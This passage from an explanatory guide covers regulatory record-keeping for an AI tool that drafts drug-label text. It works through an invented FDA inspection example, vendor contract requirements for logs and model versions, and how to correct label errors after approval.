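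Whether prompts belong in the permanent file is partly a matter of judgement. A guest column in Clinical Leader (2026) argues that the FDA should preserve any Elsa prompts or summaries its staff use in correspondence with a company, along with the staff's reasons for adopting them. The same reasoning applies to a company's own decisions. The column also warns that prompts can contain trade secrets, and a prompt about the nine liver cases would contain patients' health data, so the company should restrict access to these files. It can delete the logs of low-risk searches after a few months.

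### Tracing one sentence through the file

In March 2028 an FDA inspector opens the tablet's US label and picks a sentence: "Measure liver enzymes before treatment and every 4 weeks for the first 6 months." She asks where "4 weeks" came from. The details are invented, and the team traces the sentence back like this:

1. **Label.** The sentence first appeared in section 5.1 of version 8, dated 3 August 2026. The file holds the supplement, the signed form and FDA's later approval letter.
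2. **Approved wording.** The same sentence is in version 12 of the core data sheet, with four signatures from 20 July and the meaning of each.
3. **Reviewer's change.** On 8 July the safety physician changed "every 6 weeks" to "every 4 weeks". Her reason was that in seven of the nine cases the injury appeared between weeks 5 and 8, and a patient tested at week 6 might not have another test until week 12.
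4. **Raw output.** The tool's draft of 7 July had "every 6 weeks", with a link to the label of a similar drug.
5. **Prompt and model.** The prompt asked for a draft warning based on a fixed set of documents. The model version matches the one in the test report that the company approved in May.
6. **Sources.** The set contains the nine case reports as they stood on 7 July, the similar drug's label and the committee's decision of 30 June.

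The inspector may think four weeks is too long, but she can open the nine reports, count the seven cases herself and see that a physician made the choice for a stated reason.

Suppose the physician edited the draft in a separate word processor and pasted in only the final text. The file has no drafts between the nine case reports and the signed wording, and none of the reports mentions a four-week interval. The physician has left the company, and her former colleagues think the figure came from the tool. They run the prompt again, but the vendor has withdrawn the old model and its replacement suggests every three months, so they still can't establish how the interval was chosen in 2026.

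The label may still be right. Another physician has to reassess the evidence and write a correctly dated note explaining what is missing from the file. The company should also look for other drafts that staff edited the same way. If someone wrote up a reason and backdated it to July 2026, that would be falsification, which is far more serious than the missing record.

A missing version number can make an accurate record look wrong. Suppose that in September 2026 a hospital's follow-up letter moved the onset of one injury from week 7 to week 15. If the file links only to the current case reports, the inspector counts six cases between weeks 5 and 8, and the physician's reason, which cites seven, looks false. With the stored versions, the inspector can see that seven was the correct count in July and ask whether anyone reconsidered the testing interval after the letter arrived.

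### What the vendor contract should require

Part 11 makes computer systems and their documentation subject to FDA inspection, so a company can't refuse an inspector because the logs belong to its vendor. FDA criticised Exer Labs for having no procedures to control its suppliers, and told the company to consider suppliers of services as well as products. DLA Piper recommends that contracts for AI tools cover data integrity, validation and change management. For a label or safety tool, that means at least the following:

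- **Model changes:** Besides the fixed version and advance notice that the company needs for retesting, the vendor provides the exact model version with every output.
- **Logs:** The company can export its prompts, outputs and access records in a readable format at any time, including after the contract ends.
- **Audit rights:** The company can inspect the vendor's controls, and the vendor must cooperate if a regulator wants to see them.
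- **Faults:** The vendor reports any fault that may have affected outputs within, say, two working days. A month's delay could use up the whole of a 15-day reporting deadline.
- **Subcontractors:** The same duties apply to any other company that runs the model, since many vendors build their tools on someone else's.

If a vendor deletes logs after 30 days and the company needs them for ten years, a contract clause requiring longer storage is weak protection, because the vendor may go out of business. It is safer for the company to copy each log into its own system when it makes the decision. A large model provider may refuse to let every customer audit it, in which case the company can ask for an independent auditor's report and rely more on its own tests.

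### When someone finds an error after approval

Suppose the company discovers that the approved US label gives the testing interval as "every 4 months" instead of "every 4 weeks". A safety physician should assess the danger the same day, because some patients may already have missed tests. If the danger is serious, the company should warn doctors without waiting for a new label.

The company's next steps depend on where the error entered. If the approved text is right and only the printed leaflet is wrong, the company has to stop using the leaflet, assess whether to recall the boxes that contain it, and print the correct version. If the error is in the approved text, the company must tell FDA, since the rule in eCFR requires applicants to notify the agency of changes to the conditions in an approved application.

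The quick route that the company used for the liver warning may not be available, because FDA limits it to newly acquired information, and a typing error that the company should have noticed in July may not qualify. The regulatory lead should therefore call FDA to agree on a route. The company also can't include the correction in its next update without disclosing it, because a supplement's cover letter must list every change it contains, according to the edition of the rule from GPO (2013), the US government's publishing office.

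If a company discovers after the 15-day reporting deadline that the tool wrongly matched a serious case to the label, it should report the case immediately with the true date of receipt. It then has to find any similar cases. If the company handles 25 cases a week and the log shows that this model version was in use for six weeks, staff have 150 cases to recheck. If nobody recorded the version, they may have to recheck a whole year, or 1,300 cases.

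Staff must not overwrite the original record when they correct it. Part 11 requires earlier entries to remain readable, so the old decision stays in the file beside the new one, with the reason for the change and the new signature. The company also has to find every place where people copied the error, including the core data sheet, local labels, translations, advertising and answers already sent to doctors.

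Fixing the one error isn't enough. Exer Labs changed its device after a complaint that a software update failed to install automatically. FDA wrote that the company should also have considered whether the problem needed a formal corrective action, and criticised it for not reviewing past quality problems for the same purpose. For the label, the investigation should cover why the tool wrote "months", why the physician who signed for the source check didn't notice, and which other labels the same people checked that week.
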